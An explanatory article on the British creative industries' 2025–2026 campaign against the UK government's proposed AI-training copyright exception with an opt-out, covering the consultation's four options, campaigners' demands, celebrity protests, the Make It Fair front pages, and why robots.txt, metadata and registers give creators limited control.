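# The British creative industries' campaign against the AI copyright opt-out, 2025–2026

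## What did the UK government propose in December 2024?

On 17 December 2024 the UK's Labour government proposed to let companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models on books, songs, photographs, news articles and other copyright works without permission, unless the owner had opted out in a recognised way (lawyers call this a rights reservation). Musicians, writers, photographers, newspapers, unions and trade bodies campaigned against the plan. The blog AI Musicpreneur lists Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa among its public opponents, and Ponsford (2026), in *UK Government backs down on plan to weaken copyright*, reports that every national newspaper gave its front page over to the slogan "Make It Fair".

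On 18 March 2026, ministers retreated from an exception with an opt-out, which "is no longer the government's preferred way forward", according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), generally known as the March 2026 report. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said more broadly in a written statement the same day that the government "no longer has a preferred option" (UK Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026).

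The UK government made its original proposal in a consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), issued jointly by its technology and culture departments. The public had ten weeks, until 25 February 2025, to respond. The consultation also covered labels on AI-generated material, copyright in works with no human author, and digital replicas (AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or likeness), but the later argument was mostly about training AI.

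### What copyright controls, and where training makes copies

Copyright lets the author of a work authorise or forbid certain acts, including copying the work, distributing copies, performing it in public and putting it online. Authors can transfer these rights, so the rights holder is often a publisher or a record label. One pop song may have several rights holders, because the composer, the lyricist, the producer of the recording and the performers each have their own rights. Rights holders usually give permission through a licence, which the user normally pays for.

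Copyright protects expression, not facts or ideas, so a journalist may report the facts in a rival's article but may not copy its wording. AI developers such as Google argue that a trained model holds learned patterns and relationships, which copyright does not cover. Many rights holders dispute that. But whatever the finished model contains, making it involves copying, and the UK government's March 2026 report describes the stages at which this happens.

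A developer first needs a dataset, often of billions of items and largely from the web. Whoever assembles the dataset may copy the works in it, and the developer copies them when downloading it. The developer then removes duplicates, breaks text into short units and turns those into numbers, or compresses images. A compressed image of a cartoon mouse is still a copy in law if it keeps the features that make the drawing original. During training, the model predicts something, such as the next word of a sentence, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, according to the result. This may create further copies. The finished model does not store each work as a database would, though it can memorise material that appears many times in its training data.

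A developer who makes such copies in the UK needs a licence unless a copyright exception allows the use without permission. British law has exceptions for quotation, news reporting, education and libraries, among others. International treaties allow governments to make exceptions only for special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests.

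### The law before the consultation

Text and data mining (TDM) means copying and analysing large amounts of material by computer, including to train AI models. The UK has had a copyright exception for TDM since 2014, in section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. It lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis, but solely for non-commercial research and with the source acknowledged where practicable. Passing the copy to someone else, or using it for another purpose, infringes copyright unless the owner agrees. A contract cannot take away the right to copy within these limits.

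Section 29A does not cover a company training a commercial product. Some developers have pointed to the exception for temporary copies, such as those a web browser keeps while displaying a page. This exception covers only copies that are transient or incidental, are an essential part of a technological process and have no independent economic significance. The UK government said in the consultation that it was unclear whether the exception applied to training generative AI. Commercial training in the UK therefore generally needs a licence, though this is open to argument in some cases.

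Ministers wrote in the same document both that copying works to train a model requires a licence unless an exception applies, and that the application of copyright law to training was "disputed". Both statements were defensible, but the remedy would be enforcement if the law was clear and developers were ignoring it, whereas uncertainty about the law would be a reason to rewrite it.

Part of the difficulty was that copying falls under the law of the country where it takes place, and large AI firms told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. The picture agency Getty Images faced this problem when it sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court. Hogan Lovells' case summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, records that Getty dropped its claim over training because it had no evidence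 that the training took place in the UK. Getty relied instead on the argument that the model was itself an "infringing copy", which the judge rejected in November 2025. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty later obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of that term.

The Conservative government had already tried to loosen the rules in June 2022, when it announced in *Artificial Intelligence and IP* an exception that would have let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it without further permission. Rights holders could still have charged for access, but not extra for mining. The music industry, among others, objected. On 1 February 2023 the science minister, George Freeman, told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals", in a debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He conceded that the government should have picked up the opposition before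 announcing the proposals, and said the lesson was to "try not to legislate in periods of political turmoil". UK Music, the industry's umbrella body, welcomed the retreat in *Cross-Party MPs Support Against Copyright Exception Leads To Key Ministerial Announcement* (2023).

In May 2023, Freeman promised a code of practice by the summer, which AI developers and rights holders would help to write (*Copyright*, written parliamentary answer, 2023). The developers and rights holders never agreed on one. When Labour ministers launched their own plan in the UK government press release *UK consults on proposals to give creative industries and AI developers clarity*, they gave the failure of the voluntary code as a reason for stepping in.

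### The four options

The consultation set out four possible courses, which people on all sides of the dispute have since referred to by number.

- Option 0: leave copyright law as it was.
- Option 1: strengthen copyright so that training always requires a licence. Firms providing AI services in the UK could not have escaped the requirement by training elsewhere.
- Option 2: create a broad exception for data mining, including commercial AI training, with few or no restrictions. The paper compared this with the law in Singapore and with "fair use" in the United States, a principle under which courts excuse some unlicensed uses.
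- Option 3: create an exception for data mining for any purpose, commercial purposes included, but let rights holders opt out of it and make developers more open about what they train on.

Ministers judged these against three objectives. Rights holders should control the use of their work and be able to seek payment for it. Developers should have easy and lawful access to large volumes of material. Both groups should be able to understand the rules, with more disclosure of what goes into models.

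Ministers objected to option 0 because they thought it would prolong the uncertainty. Court cases would take years and might never settle the matter. They accepted that option 1 offered creators a clear route to payment, but thought it "highly likely" to make the UK less competitive than the EU or the United States. Some of the most capable models might never reach British users, and AI firms might not buy more licences anyway. Option 2 would have suited developers but left rights holders unable to control or charge for the use of their work. Ministers also doubted that a very broad exception would comply with the UK's treaty obligations.

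### The case for option 3

Ministers presented option 3 as a balance between these positions. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it part of a "balanced package", and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said creative people should be able to "know and control how their content is used by AI firms".

The UK government reasoned that developers avoided training in the UK because the law there was unclear or unfavourable. A clear exception would bring some of that work to Britain, where British copyright law would apply to the copying. Owners of valuable material would opt out and sell licences, and developers could train on the rest without a licence. The government expected this remaining material to be "usually lower value". A news publisher, for instance, might routinely reserve its rights and then negotiate with AI companies. The government's press release gave the example of a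 photographer who posts pictures on a blog, opts out, and can be confident that no generative AI developer will use them without a licence.

In strictly legal terms, option 3 would have reduced creators' control over their work. Novelists already had the right to refuse commercial copying in the UK, and under option 3 they would have lost it unless they opted out. Ministers could still promise greater control because they were comparing their plan with current practice, in which developers often trained on works without asking and creators had no way to find out. Compared with that, an opt-out might well be an improvement, provided that developers obeyed it and that enough of them trained where British law could compel them to. The second condition was a large assumption, and by March 2026 the government itself was no longer sure that an exception would decide where many firms trained their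 models.

The exception came with conditions that critics of the plan did not always mention. It would have covered only works the developer could lawfully access, though these included anything the rights holder had made available on the open internet. If a rights holder had opted out through an agreed mechanism, copying the work for training without a licence would have infringed copyright. Where a work had several rights holders, an opt-out by any one of them would have been enough to require a licence.

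The government also promised not to introduce the exception without transparency measures and an effective way to opt out. Bryant (2024), the minister for the creative industries, told Parliament that the plan depended on introducing "a workable technical system of rights reservation". No such system existed, and the paper acknowledged that the available tools had "significant technical limitations" and that too few developers and rights holders used common standards. It proposed machine-readable opt-outs, which software can detect and obey, in formats as standardised as possible, with regulation if necessary.

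The government also asked what a developer should do when one copy of a work carried an opt-out but others did not, what the penalty should be for ignoring an opt-out, and how much detail companies should disclose. Ministers suggested that companies might have to name specific works and datasets, identify their web crawlers (the programs that collect pages from the internet) or keep records, but worried about trade secrets and the burden on small firms. They thought legislation might be needed to create a transparency duty, a legal obligation on developers to disclose which copyright works they had used, but did not commit to introducing one.

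The UK government pointed out that the publisher or other company to which a creator had licensed a work would often have the final say over an opt-out. Creators who wanted a say would have to secure it by contract, and some had already complained that standard terms left them little choice.

Option 3 was an outline with the hard parts still to be designed, and according to the paper, ministers had not settled on the precise form of any legislation. Even so, the government favoured it over the other three options. The chapter describing it was titled "Our proposed approach", and the law firm Linklaters thought policy would very likely end up there.

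### The European model

The scheme already existed in EU law. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to allow copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless rights holders have expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. Miners may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires. Unlike section 29A, the article is not limited to non-commercial research.

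Ministers saw the proposal's resemblance to EU law as an advantage, since many AI firms and rights holders already had to work with the European rules. They intended to improve on those rules by clarifying what counted as a valid opt-out, which had caused confusion in the EU, and by making the exception depend on transparency measures from the start. The EU had put its disclosure rule in a separate law, the AI Act, which obliges providers of AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The UK government admitted that it did not know whether the European opt-out had produced more licensing.

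The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had also not decided how far Article 4 extends to training generative AI. Courts in Hamburg have applied it to copies made while assembling a dataset for AI training. A broader case reached the Court of Justice after Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news websites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training on press articles falls within publishers' exclusive rights or whether the TDM exception permits it.

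On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), his reasons were that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press publications. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he still addressed the substance, concluding that training involves acts of reproduction and examining whether Article 4 exempts them. The opinion does not bind the judges. If they follow the recommendation, they will leave that question for another case.

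## Who campaigned against the opt-out, and how did they begin?

Creators' organisations were objecting to unlicensed AI training months before the government proposed an opt-out. On 7 August 2024 a coalition of unions, trade associations and other creators' groups, with more than 500,000 members between them, wrote to the chief executives of AI companies. Their letter, the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Protected Works* (2024), said that nobody had permission to train on their members' work without a specific licence. They said developers should ask in advance, pay for past as well as future uses, credit the creators, and accept that some would refuse on ethical grounds.

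Anna Ganley, who chairs the alliance and runs the Society of Authors, told a House of Lords inquiry that the two bodies had written to more than 70 technology companies. Few replied, and most of those that did said they already had a lawful basis for using the material, according to the transcript in the Communications and Digital Committee's *AI and copyright* (2025).

That autumn, Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer who had once worked at Stability AI, started a one-sentence public statement calling the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind those works". Fortune (2024) reported on 22 October that thousands of artists had signed it, including Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, Robert Smith of The Cure and the members of Radiohead. It had more than 31,000 signatures by the time the British Copyright Council signed. The statement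 was international and did not mention British law.

On 16 December, the day before the consultation opened, companies and creators' groups launched the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. Its members included the Creators' Rights Alliance, Guardian News & Media, the Financial Times, the publisher Pan Macmillan, Getty Images, the Motion Picture Association, the librarians' association CILIP and the parenting website Mumsnet.

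The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Principles and Statement* argues that technology firms should pay for the books, music and journalism that go into their models, just as they pay for the electricity that runs their data centres. The coalition's members said they wanted a thriving licensing market and offered to work with AI companies to build one. By 19 December the coalition had rejected the government's plan. SiliconANGLE's *UK coalition of creatives rejects government plan on AI copyright exemption* (2024) noted that creative workers generally preferred an opt-in, under which developers would have to ask first.

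### The organisations and their demands

UK Music, the Society of Authors and the News Media Association gave evidence to the Lords inquiry on 4 November 2025, and peers pressed them to say exactly what they wanted the government to do. Other groups had set out their demands in letters and policy statements.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Rights in AI Coalition | Publishers, record labels, news groups, picture agencies, collecting societies and creators' bodies | No new exception; licences before training; enough disclosure to enforce copyright |
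| Creators' Rights Alliance | More than 500,000 individual creators, through their unions and associations | Consent from the creator as well as any company that owns the rights; payment, credit, and removal of works used without permission |
| UK Music | Ten bodies from across the commercial music industry, both businesses and creators | No weakening of copyright; records of which music developers copied, when and where |
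| Council of Music Makers | Musicians, songwriters, producers and managers, through five of those ten bodies | Explicit consent from each music-maker and a fair share of all AI income |
| Society of Authors | 12,500 writers, illustrators and literary translators | Disclosure of the specific works used, compensation for past copying, and labels on AI output |
| News Media Association | Publishers of about 900 national, regional and local titles | No new exception; a register of web crawlers; an obligation on AI developers operating in the UK to negotiate with rights holders |

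These memberships overlap considerably, so the figures cannot be added together. The Musicians' Union, for example, belongs to UK Music and the Council of Music Makers, and it signed the Creators' Rights Alliance's letter. The performers' union Equity, the National Union of Journalists (NUJ), the Writers' Guild of Great Britain and several photographers' bodies also signed the letter. The Guild responded to the consultation too, and on its campaign page, *Writers and AI*, it asks supporters to sign a petition for a law requiring AI firms to disclose their training data.

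Nearly all of these groups demanded consent, payment and transparency, and they treated the three as connected. A songwriter who does not know that a company has copied her song can neither sue nor negotiate a price. Tom Kiehl, UK Music's chief executive, therefore called transparency "key to enforcing copyright law". He told the Communications and Digital Committee that recordings and compositions already carry standard identification codes, which developers could use to log what they copied. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Written evidence (AIC0001)*, from December 2025, argues that owners should not have to start an expensive lawsuit just to find out whether a model's developer has used their work. By then the coalition had more than 70 members, some of them AI businesses.

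Campaigners often said that copyright law was a "gold standard" and needed no change, but several wanted considerably more than option 0, the consultation's do-nothing choice. The coalition asked ministers to make clear that anyone offering a model in the UK must have trained it in line with British copyright law, even if the training took place abroad. This demand was closer to option 1, the plan to strengthen copyright. Owen Meredith, the News Media Association's chief executive, compared models trained abroad to imported goods made from parts stolen in Britain. The coalition also wanted legislation on transparency.

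### Whose consent?

Songwriters and record companies both stood to lose from option 3, but they disagreed about who should decide, and who should be paid, when an AI company asked for a licence.

Both positions appeared in statements made on the day the consultation opened, which Music Week collected in *Music industry voices concerns as UK government launches consultation on copyright*. Jo Twist, chief executive of the record labels' association, the BPI, said the exception would be "hugely damaging to our national interest" and would give overseas technology companies a subsidy worth billions of pounds. She supported a strong licensing market but did not say whether musicians should have a veto over the licences their labels granted. The Council of Music Makers wanted musicians to have that veto, and said either the rights holder or the technology company must obtain each music-maker's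 explicit consent before an AI model used their music, lyrics, likeness or voice.

The Council of Music Makers' *Five fundamentals for music and AI*, published more than a year earlier, had ruled out any licence in which a label or publisher merely inferred consent. The law firm Bird & Bird noted that the Ivors Academy, which represents songwriters and composers, and the Musicians' Union stressed the use of creators' work without permission or fair payment, while UK Music and the BPI concentrated on the commercial risk that an exception would undercut an emerging licensing market.

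This became an open quarrel when the large labels began to make deals. In 2024 Universal Music sued Udio, a service that generates music from written prompts, alleging that it had trained on copyright recordings without authorisation. The two companies reached an agreement in late October 2025. A few days later Kiehl, whose organisation represents both labels and musicians, told peers that the deal was a sign that a licensing market was developing. The five bodies in the Council of Music Makers, which make up half of UK Music's membership, were much less pleased.

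The Council of Music Makers' *Action Required* accused the industry of "misleading rhetoric" and "deceitful buzzwords" for describing such deals as good for artists. It demanded that musicians have control over how AI companies used their music, both in training and in what the models generated, and a share of all AI income, including lump sums, equity stakes and legal settlements. It said consent "must be opt-in, not opt-out", making the same demand of the labels that the labels had made of the government. According to Complete Music Update, musicians also wanted to know how Universal would share the money from Udio with individual artists and songwriters.

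Journalists had a similar dispute with newspaper publishers. In an NUJ survey, freelance journalists objected to AI companies training on their work, and most wanted compensation when it happened. Press Gazette reported that publishers' AI deals typically paid freelances nothing. Le Monde in France shared 25% of its AI licensing revenue, but only with staff, and the Scandinavian publisher Schibsted also paid only staff. The NUJ (2025) told freelances that they had no way to license their work to AI companies or claim compensation, and asked for their views on a scheme to collect and distribute such payments.

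Book publishers had done more to involve authors. Ganley told the Lords committee that publishers such as HarperCollins had licensed books for training with each author's consent, under separate terms and for a one-off fee. The fee covers use in perpetuity because a model's training on a book cannot be undone.

Meredith said that some of his members could negotiate directly with large AI firms but that many local publishers could not. Several campaigners saw collective licensing, in which one organisation grants licences on behalf of many rights holders who share the proceeds, as the solution for small firms and individuals. PRS for Music already does this for songwriters and music publishers, and Kiehl said it had distributed £1 billion.

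Defeating option 3 would not have settled any of these disputes, because they were about contracts that the companies in the coalition had not promised to rewrite.

### Paul McCartney and Elton John

In remarks that the Guardian published on 10 December 2024, a week before the consultation opened, Paul McCartney said that AI "could just take over". He worried about young composers and writers who might have no other way to make a career. The Paul McCartney Project's *Paul McCartney issues a statement regarding the risks AI poses to music* (2024) reproduces his words. He was talking about AI in general, since ministers had not yet published their plan.

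Paul McCartney criticised the plan in an interview broadcast on BBC One on 26 January 2025. He said that young musicians "write a beautiful song, and they don't own it", and "anyone who wants can just rip it off". Somebody was making money from the music, he argued, and it should be "the guy who sat down and wrote Yesterday", his own song. He told ministers it was their job to protect people like him, and warned that without protection there would be no creative artists left. His remarks appear in the BBC's *Paul McCartney*, published shortly before the broadcast.

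McCartney told the BBC that AI was "great" and had its uses, but "shouldn't rip creative people off". In 2023 he and Ringo Starr had used it to extract John Lennon's voice from an old demo tape so they could finish the Beatles song "Now and Then".

His claim about ownership was wrong as a description of the law. Young songwriters would still have owned their songs under option 3, though they would have had to opt out to stop developers training on them. The claim is more reasonable as a prediction of what would happen if the opt-out failed. The BBC reported that critics doubted whether one writer could notify thousands of AI services or track a work across the internet.

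Elton John backed McCartney in the Sunday Times the same day. He said the "wheels are in motion" to let AI companies "ride roughshod over the traditional copyright laws that protect artists' livelihoods". He warned that large technology companies would gain free and easy access to music, train on it and produce competing songs, which would "dilute and threaten young artists' earnings even further". He added that new musicians were already struggling with the rising cost of touring. *Elton John warns AI plans would 'threaten' artist earnings* (McLaughlin, 2025) also reported the government's response that it would do nothing until it was sure the plan gave artists "clarity, control and transparency".

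Elton John had explained more precisely than McCartney how musicians might lose money, but gave no figures. He also said the "musician community rejects it wholeheartedly". No prominent British musician appears to have defended option 3 that winter.

Both men signed a letter to The Times on 25 February 2025, the consultation's last day. Its 34 signatories included the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the playwright Tom Stoppard, the composer Andrew Lloyd Webber and the singers Kate Bush and Dua Lipa, as well as the film producer Barbara Broccoli and the literary agent Andrew Wylie. The Beatles Bible's *Paul McCartney co-signs letter demanding creative copyright against AI* (2025) reprints the text. The signatories called the proposal a "wholesale giveaway of rights and income" to big technology companies and said it would harm new and young artists most.

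The signatories also asked the government to accept Beeban Kidron's amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which would make AI companies obey UK copyright law wherever they were based. Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, had persuaded peers to pass them. Bloomberg's *Elton John, Dua Lipa Urge UK to Rethink AI Copyright Plans* (2025) reported that a larger group of more than 400 artists signed another open letter in May 2025, while Parliament was still arguing over the bill.

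### The silent album

On the day the Times letter appeared, musicians released *Is This What We Want?*, a nearly silent album of twelve tracks recorded in empty studios and performance spaces. The track titles, read in order, form the sentence "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI ...". The empty rooms represented what the musicians expected to happen to their profession if the government went ahead. Newton-Rex organised the project. Beni Giles, the producer, asked for the faint background noise of a deserted room, with a humming amplifier or a fan if necessary, rather than complete silence.

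The album credited more than 1,000 musicians as co-writers. Its website, Is This What We Want? (2025), names Kate Bush, Annie Lennox, Damon Albarn, Billy Ocean, Yusuf / Cat Stevens and the film composer Hans Zimmer, along with classical performers such as the King's Singers and the tenor Ian Bostridge. With so many co-writers and only twelve recordings, the album was in effect a petition. MusicRadar understood that one of the recordings came from Bush's studio. She released a one-line statement with it, which Richards quoted in Rolling Stone UK: "In the music of the future, will our voices go unheard?"

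The album reached number 38 in the UK album downloads chart, and the organisers gave the profits to the charity Help Musicians. They released a vinyl edition on 8 December 2025, when the government had still not abandoned its plan. McCartney contributed a bonus track, just under three minutes of tape hiss and occasional clatter in an empty studio. His website announced it on 17 November in *Paul joins music industry protest against AI with silent song release* (2025). The record cost £28, and the organisers promised all profits from sales to the same charity (Is This What We Want?, *Vinyl release, with bonus track from Paul McCartney*).

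### Make It Fair

The musicians released the album to coincide with Make It Fair, the News Media Association's newspaper campaign. On 25 February, national and regional daily papers wrapped their front pages in an identical advertisement and devoted their website home pages to the same message. Weekly titles followed over the next week. According to Nation.Cymru, the Society of Editors, the PPA (the magazine publishers' association) and the BPI backed the campaign. Printweek's *'Tech giants should not profit from stolen content'* called this co-operation between rival media groups "extremely unusual".

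According to the cover, the government wanted to change the law so that big technology platforms could use British creative content to power their AI models "without our permission or payment". Readers could scan a QR code to reach a web page for writing to their MP. In the Make it Fair press release, Meredith said that the government's plan would "essentially make it legal to steal content", and Newton-Rex said it would give away the life's work of musicians, writers and artists.

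Neither the text on the cover nor the press release mentioned that rights holders could opt out. The organisers evidently thought this right was worth little in practice, but they asked the public to protest without telling them about it.

Some editorials inside the papers did discuss the opt-out. The Sun compared it to leaving a note asking a gang of jewel thieves not to take the gold. The Guardian thought the consultation's terms favoured big technology companies, and The Times distinguished between using data to help the health service and feeding Sting's back catalogue to a machine that would imitate it. The Daily Star's editor acknowledged the paper's own stake, saying the government "should back us to be paid". These examples come from *News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition* (Maher, 2025), a survey of that day's press.

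Ponsford's later statement that every national newspaper gave up its front page is slightly too broad. Maher found that the Financial Times and the Racing Post appear to have been exceptions. The Independent, which no longer has a print edition, used its home page. The Financial Times still opposed the proposals. It belonged to the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, and earlier that month its policy chief had told Parliament that they would be "a huge mistake".

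Newspapers were therefore reporting on a campaign that they were also running and hoped to profit from. News agencies and broadcasters had an interest too. In a report on McCartney's interview, carried by the Lewiston Tribune (2025), the Associated Press disclosed that it belonged to the coalition. The BBC, ITN, Sky and Channel 4 joined other television companies in a submission against the opt-out. The News Media Association also lobbied Parliament directly. InPublishing reported that, in a Lords debate, the Earl of Clancarty praised the "excellent briefing" the association had sent to peers.

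There is little reason to doubt the reports of what McCartney or Elton John said, because their words are on record. The front pages are good evidence that publishers agreed with one another, but weaker evidence of public opinion, because publishers bought none of that space and did not have to persuade a sceptical editor to grant it. None of the editorials in Maher's survey defended the government's plan, so readers would have had to look elsewhere for the case in its favour.

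Politicians still responded quickly. On 26 February, Parliament's culture and technology committees jointly urged the government not to introduce the exception at that point (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. lawmakers back artists' protest against government plans*). Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the culture committee, cited the "groundswell of concern" across the creative industries. She also objected that the tools needed to enforce an opt-out did not yet exist.

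## Why did creators say an opt-out would not give them control?

Under option 3, songwriters who wanted to keep a song out of AI training would have had to say so in a form that software could read, and then rely on developers to look for it. Many creators said they could not do this for most copies of their work. The composer Newton-Rex, who later organised the silent album, had made the fullest case against opt-outs a month before the consultation opened. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024) raised ten objections and concluded that they offer only "the illusion of control".

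Nobody has found a full answer to his objection about copies on other people's websites. His claim that refusing AI training meant disappearing from search engines was weaker, and so was his explanation of why so few people opt out.

### How a creator could say no

A website owner can place a text file called robots.txt at the top level of the site. The format began as a way to stop crawlers overloading servers, and many owners now use it to refuse AI training. The file lists which pages each named crawler may visit. To keep out OpenAI's training crawler, for instance, the owner adds an entry for GPTBot that disallows the whole site. A compliant crawler stays away, but the file cannot block one that ignores it.

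Creators can also attach a refusal to the work itself, so that it travels with the file, by using metadata, the information stored inside a digital file alongside the song, picture or text. The UK government described several such schemes in its March 2026 report. One is TDMRep, a protocol that was written for the EU's opt-out and can cover a whole site or a single image or e-book. Another is Content Credentials, a standard for recording where a file came from. Adobe said creators could add a "do not train" tag to it.

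With a central register, creators would list the works they wanted to withhold, and developers would check their datasets against the list. This could catch copies that a developer had already collected, even if their metadata had been altered or removed. But somebody would have to build and run the register, and developers would have to use it. The European Commission has ordered a study of whether such a register is feasible.

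### One song in four places

Suppose a songwriter posts a recording on her own website, licenses it to a client for an advert on the client's site, and releases it on a streaming service. A fan then uploads a holiday video with the song as its soundtrack, without asking her. She doesn't want AI companies to train on any of these copies.

| Copy | robots.txt | Metadata | Central register |
|---|---|---|---|
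| Her own website | Works if her hosting company lets her change the file | Works if developers look for it | Works if developers check the register |
| The client's advert | Only the client can block crawlers | May disappear when the client edits the song into the advert | Software must recognise the song under a voice-over |
| The streaming service | Only the service can block crawlers | Works if the service keeps it and developers look for it | Works if developers check the register |
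| The fan's video | Only the video site can block crawlers | Probably lost | Software must recognise the song under other sounds |

She controls only one of the four robots.txt files, and she may not know that the fan's video exists. Newton-Rex gives a similar example of a newspaper article that readers share as screenshots. Rasin (2025) describes an artist who opts out on her own site while copies of her pictures remain on Instagram, and considers effective consent "essentially impossible" under a scheme based on web addresses.

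An opt-out recorded in a file's metadata should travel with the file, but metadata often gets lost. Music organisations told the government that a third party may remove it each time someone copies a recording, for example by dubbing it into a video, and photographers complained that platforms strip it from their pictures. Newton-Rex also wrote that there is no way to add metadata to text. This is true of a paragraph copied out of an e-book, although the e-book itself can carry a TDMRep statement.

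A register looks more promising if software can recognise the work. The BPI, the record labels' association, pointed out that online platforms already use recognition software to filter uploads, and that the makers of one AI music model had used it to remove copyright recordings before training. Newton-Rex had argued that such software would miss altered versions, bootleg concert recordings and individual parts of a larger work, such as a song's lyrics. A register might therefore protect the songwriter's own recording fairly well, but protect her song less well when another band records it.

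The consultation also did not settle which copies of a work a refusal would legally cover. According to the government's summary of the responses, rights holders wanted a refusal made in one place to cover every copy, while AI developers wanted it to count only where and when their crawler collected the work. OpenAI warned that otherwise each new training run would need a legal review to check for newly reserved works. The songwriter's refusal would have covered the fan's video only under the rights holders' proposal, and even then a developer might never have connected the two.

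Many rights holders thought option 3's requirement of lawful access would exclude pirated copies. But a crawler cannot easily detect whether the person who uploaded a video had permission to use its music. Technology companies themselves told the government that much online material carried no information about who owned it.

Newton-Rex also discussed smart glasses, whose cameras might film a painting or a printed page. Meta had confirmed that it might train on images from its glasses, and these images would not carry the original's web address or metadata. He did not estimate how much training data might be collected this way.

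### The work of opting out

Copyright arises automatically when an author writes something down, but the author has to claim an opt-out. Newton-Rex listed the places where he had published his own music and writing, including MySpace, SoundCloud, Spotify, Apple Music, two sheet-music publishers, and various newspapers and journals, and suspected he had forgotten some. In *Generative AI opt-outs are unfair and unworkable*, he invited other musicians to try the same. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the consultation that opting out would be "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for large numbers of works.

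The UK government largely accepted this in the impact assessment it published with the March 2026 report. Rights holders would have to learn about the system, set up their opt-outs, and keep checking whether anyone had removed a tag or evaded a block. Even people who decided not to opt out would spend time finding out what the decision meant. The government did not quantify these costs, but said they would take a larger share of a small firm's budget than a big one's.

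Many artists had never heard of robots.txt, the main tool for opting out. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu, Luo and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who shared their work online and found that 59% did not know the term. Of the 38 who did know it and had their own website, 27 had never used it to control crawlers, most often because they did not know how. Artists in general may be even less familiar with robots.txt, because the researchers recruited through artists' own networks and many respondents already used software to protect their pictures from AI.

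Liu and colleagues then examined 1,182 websites belonging to members of two American artists' associations. More than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services, and of those, only the paid version of Wix let artists edit robots.txt themselves. Squarespace offered a switch to refuse AI crawlers, which 17% of its artists had turned on. Carbonmade, a small portfolio service, refused some AI crawlers for all its users. On most of the other services, artists could not opt out through robots.txt without moving their sites elsewhere.

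Google told the consultation that site owners said they understood robots.txt and could use it well. This may be true of people who manage websites for a living, but the artists' survey suggests that it is not true of many artists. Explaining robots.txt could remove some of the difficulty. After reading a short explanation, three-quarters of the artists who had not known about it said they would probably use it.

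### How many people opt out

Newton-Rex argued that most people who could opt out never do, because they do not realise they can. He cited Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. In July 2024 it reported that 16% of the 100 most-visited sites on its network blocked AI crawlers, compared with 8.8% of the top 1,000 and about 3% of the top million. He also cited AudioSparx, a music library where only 10% of members opted out of a training deal with Stability AI.

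He contrasted these figures with a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, in which 95% said AI companies must ask permission before using their work.

The figures show that opting out was rare, but they are a poor measure of how many creators wanted to opt out and failed. Cloudflare counted websites, whose owners often do not hold the rights in what they publish. It also found that AI crawlers visited only about 39% of the top million sites, so many owners had little reason to act. AudioSparx members were deciding whether to leave a negotiated deal, and some may have liked its terms. Newton-Rex himself gives other reasons people might not opt out, including worries about search traffic and a preference for waiting to see what happens.

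Businesses with an obvious interest in the matter opted out much more often. As evidence of low uptake, Newton-Rex cites a February 2024 count by the trade title Press Gazette, in which more than 40% of the 100 leading English-language news sites blocked no AI crawlers. But that also means well over a third, and probably more than half, blocked at least one.

A newer study, *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), examined 3.4 million websites in October 2026 in five countries where an opt-out has legal force: Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. These figures are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, an organisation that gathers web pages in bulk, and left out many sites that block its crawler. A random sample of Slovak sites gave 4.3%,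 compared with 2.9% for the Slovak list. Even 4.3% is a small share seven years after the EU adopted its opt-out rule.

Website platforms made many of these opt-out decisions for site owners. Between 60% and 95% of sites opted out on platforms that refused AI training by default, compared with no more than 2.1% on platforms where owners had to turn on the refusal themselves. One e-commerce platform, Shoptet, accounted for 78% of all Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones.

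This supports Newton-Rex's view that most people will not act if the burden is on them. It also suggests a remedy he did not consider in his essay. Hosting companies could opt everyone out and let those who are willing opt back in. For sites on those platforms, the result would be close to the opt-in that campaigners wanted, though it would protect only the copies on those sites. According to Lawenda, it is unsettled whether European law would accept a platform's default as the rights holder's own decision.

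Creators predicted that so few people would manage to opt out that option 3 would work like option 2, the broad exception with no opt-out. Several AI companies predicted the opposite, with so many opting out that the exception would be useless to them. Ministers wrote in the March 2026 report that either could happen. The European figures make the creators' prediction look more likely for ordinary websites, but not for major publishers. Nearly a third of the German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular had opted out.

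### Crawlers that ignore a refusal

In the artists' survey, 77% of those who had not previously heard of robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it. If copyright did not stop the companies, one asked, why "would a polite notice on a website?"

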